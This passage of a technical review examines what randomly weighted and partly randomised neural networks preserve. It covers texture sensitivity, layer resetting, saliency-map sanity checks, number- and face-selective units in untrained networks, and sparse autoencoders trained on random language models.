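Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz ran the experiment most like the hybrid VGG-16, first in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) and then, with more analysis, in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020). They compared AlexNet with recordings from macaque V1 and the next visual area, V2. V2 neurons respond more strongly to natural textures than to noise images with the same Fourier spectrum, but V1 neurons on average do not. Because the spectra match, a unit has to tell the two kinds of image apart by how their edges are arranged rather than by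 their dominant orientation or overall contrast.

The measure of this preference is the modulation index, where $r_{\text{tex}}$ and $r_{\text{noise}}$ are a unit's responses to textures and to noise:

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{tex}} - r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{tex}} + r_{\text{noise}}}$$

An index of 0.18 means that the response to textures is 44% stronger. The average was about 0.12 in V2 and close to zero in V1. In the trained AlexNet, it was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second.

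Laskar and colleagues also searched the second layer for 103 units whose average indices for 15 texture families best matched those of 103 recorded V2 neurons. They measured the fitting error as the distance between the two sets of 15 averages, on images they had not used to choose the units. They repeated this with three ways of choosing or weighting units, so the results below are ranges.

| First layer | Second layer | Average index in the second layer | Fitting error |
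|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 0.18 | 0.19–0.24 |
| Trained | Random | 0.05 | Between the trained and fully random cases (shown only in a graph) |
| Random | Random | 0.01 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Trained weights, shuffled | Trained weights, shuffled | Not given | Slightly lower than with random weights, but still poor (shown only in a graph) |

Since the V2 average is about 0.12, units with no preference would have an error of at least $\sqrt{15} \times 0.12 \approx 0.46$. The errors were 0.50 to 0.53, so the search found almost nothing useful among the random units. Even 103 trained units picked at random, with no fitting, had a smaller error of 0.37. Stacking three or four random layers didn't help either.

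The network with only a random second layer is a hybrid with $\ell^* = 1$. Its second layer had a higher index than its trained first layer, 0.05 against −0.04. As with contrast in the hybrid VGG-16, a property became easier to see in single units after a random layer. The property was much weaker when the first layer was random too, so it depended on the random layer's input. Laskar and colleagues suggest that trained first-layer filters help because they match the frequencies and orientations common in natural images. In the 2018 version, they conclude that training the first layer alone "went a long way" towards a good fit, but in the 2020 version they write only "some way". The second description seems fairer, given that the index fell from 0.18 to 0.05.

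In the shuffled network, Laskar and colleagues rearranged the trained weights within each filter, which keeps their values, and therefore their sum, but destroys their spatial pattern. This is a simple case of random weights with matched statistics. The network's poor fit implies that texture sensitivity needs the spatial arrangement of the weights as well as the right values.

The random weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than AlexNet's usual starting weights. This could be a problem because AlexNet divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighbouring channels, so the size of the weights can affect the results, unlike in a VGG-16 with zero biases. But removing this normalisation from the network with a random second layer changed the fit only mildly, so the problem is probably not serious.

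Laskar and colleagues also fitted the trained VGG-16, where the error fell most between the second and third pooling steps, from 0.42 to 0.15 with one method. Texture sensitivity therefore develops around convolutional layers 5 to 7, where orientation information also starts to fall. This fits the idea that these layers combine edges into more complex features, but all the random controls used AlexNet, so it is unclear how much this pattern in VGG-16 depends on training.

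### Resetting one layer

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, changed one layer of a trained network at a time, left the others alone, and measured how often the network misclassified images. They either returned the layer to the weights it had before training (re-initialisation) or drew new weights from the same distribution as those initial weights (re-randomisation). They call a layer "critical" if the change ruins classification and "ambient" if it makes little difference.

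In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Re-initialising the first layer, by resetting it to its starting weights, also greatly reduced accuracy, but re-initialising the other layers barely reduced it. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, more of the lower layers were sensitive to re-initialisation, but the upper ones were again robust.

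Residual networks had critical layers scattered through their depth. These networks have several stages, each a series of blocks, and most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input. The first block of a stage has no such copy because the grid changes size there, and these first blocks were often critical. Most of the other blocks could be reset without much harm. Those that tolerated re-initialisation also tolerated re-randomisation, probably because the copied input outweighed whatever the random block added.

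The table gives error rates in per cent and leaves out the first block of each stage. The fourth column averages the results of resetting the remaining blocks one at a time. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which all the remaining blocks either kept their random starting weights or were absent.

| Network | Images | Fully trained | One block re-initialised | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
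|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a block did more harm in the smaller network and on the harder task. Random blocks were worse than none in ResNet-50 but considerably better than none in ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

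Layers that tolerate being reset individually may not tolerate being reset together. When Zhang and colleagues re-initialised all the upper layers of a fully connected network at once, accuracy fell sharply, although resetting alternate layers worked fairly well. We therefore can't predict how a hybrid with ten random layers will behave from testing those layers separately.

A trained network can still work when a layer is returned to its starting weights but fail when that layer is given fresh random weights. The starting weights contain no information about the images, but the other layers may have adapted to them during training. Zhang and colleagues found that how far a layer's weights had moved during training did not explain which layers were robust. Fresh random weights are the cleaner choice for a hybrid because the early layers learn from error signals that pass back through the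 later layers, so their trained weights may partly depend on the later layers' starting weights.

Classification error also doesn't directly measure how much feature information a layer preserves. A re-randomised layer might preserve everything about the image and still ruin classification, because the layers above it were trained on a different pattern of activations. A layer could also lose information about contrast without affecting the error. Whether a layer is critical or ambient therefore doesn't establish whether it prunes information.

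The robust upper layers suggest that pruning could depend on how hard the task is. If VGG's upper layers hardly need their trained weights to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, they may also prune less than the upper layers of a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Repeating the contrast hybrids with a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 would test this.

### Retraining around frozen layers

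Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer relative of AlexNet on half of ImageNet's categories. They kept the first $n$ layers and gave all later layers new random weights, which made the network a hybrid with $\ell^* = n$. Then they froze the first $n$ layers and trained the rest on the same categories.

The original network had an accuracy of 62.5%. Retraining the later layers recovered all of it when one or two layers were frozen, but not when three to six were. The loss was largest at four and five, even though the original weights for the later layers would have given full accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in ways that the later layers could not relearn alone. Training all the layers together removed the loss.

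They also froze layers taken from a network trained on the other half of the categories. When both halves were random selections, accuracy with seven transferred layers was about 8 percentage points below that of the original network. When one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones, the gap was about 25 points. This comparison measures how specific the trained layers are to their task, which a hybrid with random later layers can't do.

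Yosinski and colleagues left the lowest layers random, froze them, and trained everything above. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was near chance with three or more. Jarrett and colleagues had earlier found random filters almost as good as trained ones, but in networks of two or three layers and on a much smaller collection of images.

Failed training is a more likely explanation for the poor result with three random layers than a loss of the information needed for classification. The network never learned even its own training images, and He and colleagues recovered photographs from much deeper random layers. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might work much better. In a separate test with no frozen layers, a faster version of their training procedure also got stuck at chance when they gave it only 5 to 100 images per category.

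Retraining the later layers therefore tests whether they can learn to use their input. Success shows that they can, but failure may come from the training procedure rather than the input. The experiment also can't show what random layers do on their own, because the retrained layers are no longer random.

### Randomising from the output down

Saliency maps mark the pixels that mattered most for a network's decision, and the simplest ones show the gradient of a category's score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained Inception v3, a deeper network than VGG-16, and randomised it block by block from the output towards the input. After each step, they compared the hybrid's map with the trained network's.

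Gradient maps changed a great deal, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method based on the channels of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. With methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many blocks were random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when the ranking also reflected whether each pixel counted for or against the category, its correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost immediately.

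The architecture can produce a convincing outline without training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a single random filter followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Around a pixel in a uniform area, the ReLUs are all on or all off, while around an edge some are on and some are off. The gradient depends only on this local pattern, so edges stand out in the map. A viewer might easily mistake these edges for evidence that the network relies on the right object.

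### Why the maps stay similar

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two tests of a map. One test measures how much the map changes when the network is randomised. The other blurs the regions the map marks as important and measures how far the category score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better on the blurring test than the gradient methods that change more under randomisation. LRP divides the score among a layer's inputs according to their contributions and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels.

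Part of the explanation is that noisy maps have an unfair advantage. Adebayo and colleagues had used several measures of similarity, including the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Even a method that only draws random dots would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the network's weights. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for squared differences. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps them pass the test.

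This objection doesn't apply to the hybrid VGG-16, because feature information compares a unit's activations with the image, not with another network's output. Binder and colleagues' other objections do apply, because they concern the partly random network itself.

They kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomised the rest, and made LRP maps with five sets of random weights. If the layer number counts ReLU and pooling steps, as PyTorch's numbering does, the trained part ends at about the sixth convolutional layer. Faces, hats, the outline of a fish, and a golf ball and flagstick still stood out in the maps, while skin, grass and the surface of a lake did not. A map of the pixels that contributed to the total activation of layer 12 already highlighted much the same areas.

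Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of the trained part for image $x$, and let $g$ be everything above it, so that the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If changing a pixel has no effect on $\phi(x)$, it has no effect on $g(\phi(x))$ either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel no importance both before and after $g$ is randomised. Some similarity between the two maps is correct, and a method could avoid it only by becoming less faithful.

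Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed. They could separate the part of the map that came through the random layer from the part that bypassed it, and only the first had changed much. To a first approximation, the network is a sum

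$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ are the randomised weights. The term $B(x)$ comes through the skip connection and stays the same for any $\theta_R$.

### Large activations tend to stay important

VGG-16 has no skip connections, but random weights still don't treat all activations equally. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single random unit. Suppose its inputs include a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, and every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The contributions of the two sets are

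$$L = \sum_{x_l\in X_L} w_l x_l, \qquad S = \sum_{x_s\in X_S} w_s x_s$$

Both are normally distributed around zero, and their standard deviations are proportional to the square roots of $\sum x_l^2$ and $\sum x_s^2$. The ratio $S/L$ of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its width is the ratio of the standard deviations, which is at most $\gamma/K$, where $\gamma = \sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}$ depends on the number of activations in each set. This gives an upper limit on the probability that the small activations contribute more than the large ones:

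$$P(S \ge L \mid L > 0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}$$

If the large activations are ten times as large as the small ones and the sets are equal in size, then $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the limit is $0.5 - \arctan(10)/\pi \approx 0.032$. So when the large activations have a positive total, the total of the small ones matches or exceeds it in at most about 3% of those draws. Ignoring signs, the small set has the larger effect in at most about 6% of all draws.

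The guarantee weakens as the small activations become more numerous. The limit rises from 3% to 10% with ten times as many, and to 25% with a hundred times as many. Binder and colleagues therefore measured activations in three trained networks and found that the probabilities were generally low, partly because many activations were zero. But they compared the largest 5–15% of activations with at most the smallest half, which leaves out many in between. The theorem also covers only one unit. For a stack of random layers, the evidence is experimental, such as the VGG-16 maps.

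Binder and colleagues add that several saliency methods, including LRP and the product of gradient and input, give more importance to inputs that contribute more to a unit. So if large activations still dominate under random weights, the image regions that caused them will still dominate the saliency map.

### What survives of the test

Binder and colleagues accept the original test's principle that changing a network's weights should change its behaviour and therefore the explanation of that behaviour. They think the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but not which of two methods that pass is better. They put this more mildly in the conference version (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023), where they warn that people can overinterpret the test if they make it a primary criterion. To improve the test, they suggest ignoring pixels to which the trained part doesn't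 respond and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, though they admit that both are hard to define for networks in general.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues separately that the choice of tasks influenced the original results, so the experiments don't fully establish that the failing methods are insensitive to the network. For example, if the object is the only thing in the picture, two quite different networks might both appropriately respond to it.

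Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages over many noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second replaces the comparison of maps with a measure of how much more complex a map becomes once the whole network is random. Because the second uses no hybrids, it avoids the problem of a trained part that stays in place. A method whose maps are equally noisy before and after randomization should also get no credit under this measure.

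Researchers still used the test in 2026, usually with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from one of its own methods hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. It calls the test a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. A high correlation is hard to interpret when so much of the network is still trained. *Playing the network backward* dropped the structural similarity index because of the same objections but kept rank correlation, although Binder and colleagues had shown that noise lowers it too.

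*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. The maps became less similar to the originals as randomisation moved from the output towards the input, but all methods collapsed completely only when randomisation reached the parts that first process the weather data. This is expected if the random layers still pass on whatever the trained part responds to.

The result of a randomisation test can still depend on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, the model's own importance map after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map. Yet the two maps, if anything, ranked the image patches in roughly opposite orders, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about chance level. Smooth maps with no negative values always have fairly high cosine similarity, as do unrelated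 patterns of ReLU activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless in practice.

### What the random layers of a hybrid inherit

The random layers of a hybrid take the trained layers' responses as input, so what they lose depends partly on those responses, as Spiridonov and colleagues' reconstruction scores also showed. Binder and colleagues' theorem shows that the strength of the responses matters too. If two photographs differ mainly in a few very strong activations at the checkpoint, those activations will probably account for most of the difference in higher layers.

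This could affect the orientation result in VGG-16. Suppose half of the channels in the fifth layer encode orientation, but their activations are only a tenth as strong as those of the other half. Those channels would supply about 1% of the variance of a typical unit in the next random layer, and orientation would be almost undetectable there. A trained layer could compensate by putting larger weights on the weak channels, but a random layer would do so only by chance. Part of the drop in the hybrid would then come from the uneven strength of the channels rather than from pooling or larger receptive fields.

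One could test this by rescaling the checkpoint layer's channels to be equally active on average before passing them to the random layers. The rescaling would leave $U$ at the checkpoint unchanged. If the later layers then retained more orientation information, uneven channel activity would explain part of the original drop. The numbers above are invented, and nobody seems to have published this test.

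In a residual network, measuring $U$ after the copied input is added to a random block's output would make random layers seem to preserve features very well. Measuring the random branch separately as well, as Binder and colleagues did for their maps, would be more informative.

The reverse of a hybrid, with random early layers and trained later ones, would help separate the effect of the later weights from that of their input. Neither Laskar and colleagues' texture results nor the VGG-16 results include this combination. If the trained later layers still reduced contrast information, the reduction would not depend on receiving trained features. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers would be receiving activation patterns unlike those in training.

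## When random networks seem to contain meaningful units

Untrained networks can contain units that pass standard tests for recognising faces or the number of dots in an image. Researchers call a unit selective if a statistical test finds that it responds differently to one category or value. Some think selective units in untrained networks show that the test is weak, much as a saliency map that changes little under randomisation suggests a weak method. Others think these units show that useful structure exists before learning. Both groups mostly accept the results but disagree about what the tests measure.

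### Counting number-selective units

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network with eight convolutional layers to classify ImageNet photographs, then showed it images of dots. The 16 numbers of dots were 1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30. To separate number from appearance, they drew the dots in three ways. In the standard set, the average dot size was the same for every number. One control set kept the total area and density of the dots constant. The other used various shapes and kept the outline around the whole group constant. Each set had seven images of each number, for a total of 336 images.

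They tested each of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within groups. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its activation (p < 0.01), the stimulus set had no significant effect, and the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets (no significant interaction).

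Of the units tested, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, like neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex. A small network trained on these units' activations judged whether two images had the same number of dots with 81% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number detectors emerge by themselves in a network trained only to recognise objects.

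Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same architecture random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and repeated the test with the same images. This time 12.8% of units were selective for number, more than in the trained network, and their average response curves also looked like those of monkey neurons. So neither the share of selective units nor their response curves are evidence that learning to recognise objects creates number detectors.

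Zhang and Wu then varied the number of images per combination. In the trained network, the share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. It also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

### Why more images mean fewer selective units

Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images relative to the number of units. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ANOVA tests one unit at a time. If no unit responded to number or appearance, about 1% would pass the number part by chance, and nearly all of those would pass the other two parts, leaving about 370 units, a tenth as many as Nasr and colleagues found.

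The requirement for two non-significant effects is a more likely cause. An effect can be non-significant because it doesn't exist or because there are too few images to detect it. Using more images makes small effects easier to detect, which helps a unit show the required effect of number but makes it harder for the other two effects to stay non-significant. With enough images, any unit whose response depends even slightly on the stimulus set will fail.

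A calculation, which doesn't come from Zhang and Wu, shows how quickly this happens. Let $f^2$ be the variance between a unit's average activations for the three sets, divided by the variance among images of the same number and set. With $N$ images in total, the average value of the ANOVA's test statistic for the stimulus set is about

$$F \approx 1 + \frac{N f^2}{2}$$

The effect is significant at p < 0.01 when $F$ is above roughly 4.6. The middle columns below are for a unit with $f^2 = 0.01$, so differences between the sets are tiny compared with variation among similar images. The last column gives the published results for the trained network.

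| Images per combination | Total images | Average $F$ for the stimulus set | Chance that the unit seems unaffected by the set | Units passing the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 2.7 | 84% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | 5.8 | 41% | About 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | 20.2 | Under 0.1% | None |

The unit is the same in every row. The interaction test gets stricter in the same way.

Since the number of passing units fell to zero, nearly every active unit in the trained network probably responds at least a little to the appearance of the dots. If many units ignored both number and appearance, about 1% of them would still pass by chance, however many images there were.

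But the units may still carry information about number. With 80 images per combination, a unit could fail the test even if number explained fifty times as much of the variance in its responses as appearance did. Zhang and Wu are right that the 9.6% figure is largely a product of the sample size, but this test doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the object recognition network has no number sense.

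They also trained a network to classify images by number, and 68.4% of its units passed. About 60% still passed with 100 images per combination, so units can pass a strict version of the test. But this network had learned from the same three stimulus sets, so ignoring the differences between them was part of its task. When Zhang and Wu made the dot sizes vary 50% more, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%.

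Neuroscientists use the same rule for real neurons, where long recordings are difficult. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, a study of crows, required only three correct trials per condition to include a neuron. Researchers testing a network can generate as many dot images as they like, and the number they choose largely determines how many selective units they find. They would do better to report how much of each unit's variance comes from number and how much from appearance, since these shares don't systematically change with sample size. For a yes-or-no test, they could require the effect of appearance to be below a stated size.

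### Are the untrained units innate number detectors?

Se-Bum Paik's group at KAIST, a South Korean university, interprets the untrained units more favourably. In an abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), the group reported number-selective units in an AlexNet whose trained weights it had randomly permuted. In its summary of the later paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021), KAIST says that "innate cognitive functions can emerge spontaneously" without learning.

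Like Laskar and colleagues' shuffled filters, the permuted network keeps its trained weight values, so it can't show on its own that training is irrelevant. Zhang and Wu's network avoids this problem because its weights did not come from training. Together, the results are good evidence that units can pass this test without training. Calling these units innate number detectors also assumes that they respond to number itself.

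Random units that seem to respond to number may respond to something simpler that changes with it, such as the total length of the dots' edges. If $n$ equal dots share a fixed total area $A$, this length is $2\sqrt{\pi A n}$, which grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If dot size is fixed, it grows with $n$. Going from 1 to 30 dots multiplies the edge length by about 5.5 in the control set with constant area and by 30 in the standard set. Random layers preserve the overall strength of edge responses fairly well, so some random units should respond to number for this reason alone. The difference between the two sets should produce an interaction between number and stimulus set, but a test with seven images per combination could miss it.

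Units that only follow edge length would respond most to the smallest or largest number. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, later tested the 2019 architecture with 600 images of zero to four dots and found that 16.91% of units were selective before training and 10.47% after it. The untrained network's preferred numbers were concentrated at the two ends of the range, which fits this pattern. Nasr and Nieder interpret the concentration as a bias towards units whose activation only rises or only falls with number. The untrained units' average responses were also much less consistent, a difference that the count of selective units doesn't show. Their standard error was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.043 after training.

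The 2021 experiment is compatible with Zhang and Wu's result, even though more than 10% of units were still selective with 600 images, or 40 per combination if divided equally. The chance of detecting an effect of the stimulus set depends mainly on the total number of images, and 600 is between the 336 that gave 9.6% in the earlier network and the 960 that gave about 2%. The numbers tested also differed, and an empty image presumably looks the same in all three stimulus sets.

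### What happens when the network learns to count

If units that respond to number before any number training are the basis of a number sense, a network that learns numbers should build on them. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, using a network with four stages named after areas of the visual pathway. The network had already learned to recognise objects, so its weights were not random. The researchers then trained it to name the number of dots in images containing one to nine, and its accuracy rose from 13.1%, near chance, to 99.6%.

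In the last stage, only 2.9% of the units that were number-selective before this training kept their preferred number. About 80% were no longer selective, and 17% preferred another number. Removing the units that kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, while removing all the other units in that stage reduced it greatly.

Of the units that were still selective, about 15% had the same preferred number as before. Randomly reassigning preferences among nine numbers would give about 11%, so the old preferences had very little influence on the new ones. The drop in selectivity is harder to interpret, because a unit that narrowly passes the ANOVA rule with one set of images may fail with another even if the network hasn't changed. Testing the original network twice, with different images, would show how much of the 80% comes from unreliable selection. The ablation results are stronger evidence,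 since they don't require the count to be accurate.

### Face-selective units

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found face-selective units in AlexNet with random weights. They counted a unit as face-selective if its activations ranked significantly higher for faces than for scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs (p < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63.

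Baek and colleagues did not correct this threshold for the number of units tested. But if no unit distinguished faces from other images, only about 22 would pass by responding more strongly to faces, so chance explains at most a small part of the result. The units also responded more strongly to new faces, including photographs from two other studies and computer-generated faces. This check matters because units selected on one set of images will always look somewhat selective on those images.

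Unlike the number rule, this test requires only a significant difference, so using more images should produce more face-selective units. Two categories of photographs always differ in some way, and a large enough sample would reveal a slight preference in almost any unit. The size of the preference is more informative than the number of selective units. Baek and colleagues measured the preference with a selectivity index and found typical values close to those of face-selective neurons in monkeys, although the spread of values differed.

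They took several steps to rule out simple image differences:

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Faces are brighter or have more contrast | Grayscale images with matched brightness and contrast |
| Faces are larger or in a different place | Matched object size and location |
| The units respond to separate parts, such as an eye | Faces cut into patches and scrambled |
| The units respond to skin or hair texture | "Texform" images, which keep the local texture but destroy the overall face |

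*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* used similar controls for nine kinds of object, setting both objects and backgrounds to a mean pixel value of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 51.

The controls for small-scale features seem to have worked. In the first two convolutional layers, 0.008% and 0.047% of units were face-selective, no more than the 0.05% expected by chance, compared with about 0.5% to 0.6% in the third to fifth layers. Responses to scrambled and texform faces were no stronger than to other objects, so texture and separate parts probably don't explain the deeper units' face selectivity.

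That leaves the coarse arrangement of light and dark. Faces in a matched set share an oval outline, with darker areas around the eyes and mouth. Each random unit is more or less a random template, and among tens of thousands, a few will fit that arrangement better than they fit a flower or a chair. The preferred images that Baek and colleagues reconstructed for these units looked roughly like faces.

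Baek and colleagues' results for other objects support this explanation. They found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a flower. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the last layer's activations tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). They conclude that faces may not be special and that objects with a simple configuration are more likely to produce selective units. The response to faces is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the untrained architecture has anything designed for faces.

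The units can still be useful. A linear decoder trained on 465 face-selective units distinguished faces from other objects almost as well as one trained on the whole layer. Training the same kind of decoder directly on the pixels would be a helpful comparison, because these carefully aligned images may be easy to tell apart without any network.

### Does stability across weight scales mean anything?

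Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its standard value. The number of face-selective units and their selectivity changed little, a result they describe as highly robust. But this is guaranteed for a ReLU network with zero biases and no normalisation, because rescaling the weights only rescales the activations. Over five layers, activations grow by a factor of $40^5$, or about 100 million, between the smallest and largest scales, but their ranking stays the same. The significance test uses only the ranking, and a selectivity index based on ratios of activations doesn't change either.

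The experiment would be a real test if the network had biases or normalisation that didn't scale with the weights. Baek and colleagues also replaced normally distributed weights with uniformly distributed ones, which changes the network, but probably not by much when each unit sums hundreds of inputs. Changing the depth, filter size or biases would show more about what the face-selective units depend on.

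Training had a larger effect. Selectivity fell when the network learned from photographs without recognisable faces, and also when it learned from ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face category. It rose when Baek and colleagues added face images to the training set. Even then, the trained network had fewer face-selective units than the untrained one but detected faces better, so the number of units alone would have been a misleading measure of the effect of training.

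### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Similar problems arise with language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the language model uses. Heap and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model. The embeddings in the table are the input vectors that represent tokens (words or parts of words).

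| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

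The evaluation used 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of what activated each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in each of a set of examples. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the noise control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model, where random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. So the score can sometimes distinguish trained from random models, but a high score in a large model is poor evidence of a learned concept.

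Many latents from the random models responded to a single token. One in a Step-0 model was active on "trainers", and another on "papers". Such latents are easy to explain, and random layers can produce them if each token always enters the model as the same vector. The noise control removes this consistency, which probably explains why it scored so badly despite its trained layers.

A different measure did separate the models. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

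$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is low for a latent that responds to one token and high for one that responds to many. Heap and colleagues calculated it from the examples that activated each latent most strongly. In trained models it increased with depth, but in random models it stayed low. High entropy alone is no sign of a meaningful concept, because the noise control had high entropy too. Only the trained models had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain.

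### Making the autoencoder random instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. This tests whether the autoencoder has found the model's own features, whereas Heap and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder's scores depend on the model having learned anything.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in the layer's activations. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

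The random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On using a single latent to identify a concept such as sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On a test of whether changing latents could edit one fact about a word without altering others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. The main experiments used activations with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training could therefore move each latent much closer to a useful feature.

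The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. In one comparison, a fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen version 79%, but completely freezing the decoder reduced this to 58%, and completely freezing the encoder reduced it to 60%. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The test of single latents was the worst at distinguishing trained from frozen versions. In one setting, a completely frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

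Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. On this data, variance explained did not show whether an autoencoder had found many of the features or missed most of them.

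## Untrained networks as models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists also compare trained networks with untrained ones to find out why some networks resemble the brain. They show the same pictures to people and to a network, then measure how well the network's activations match the brain's responses. If an untrained network matches about as well as a trained one, the architecture may explain the match. Several studies since 2020 have reported such results, and in some of them the untrained network matched better. In one case, however, the untrained network's advantage depended on a step in preparing the brain data.

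### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

The brain data usually come from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each picture produces a pattern of responses across the voxels of a brain area and a pattern of activations across the units of a network layer. Voxels don't correspond to particular units, so researchers have to compare the two patterns indirectly.

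Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of dissimilarities. For every two images $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r_{ij}$$
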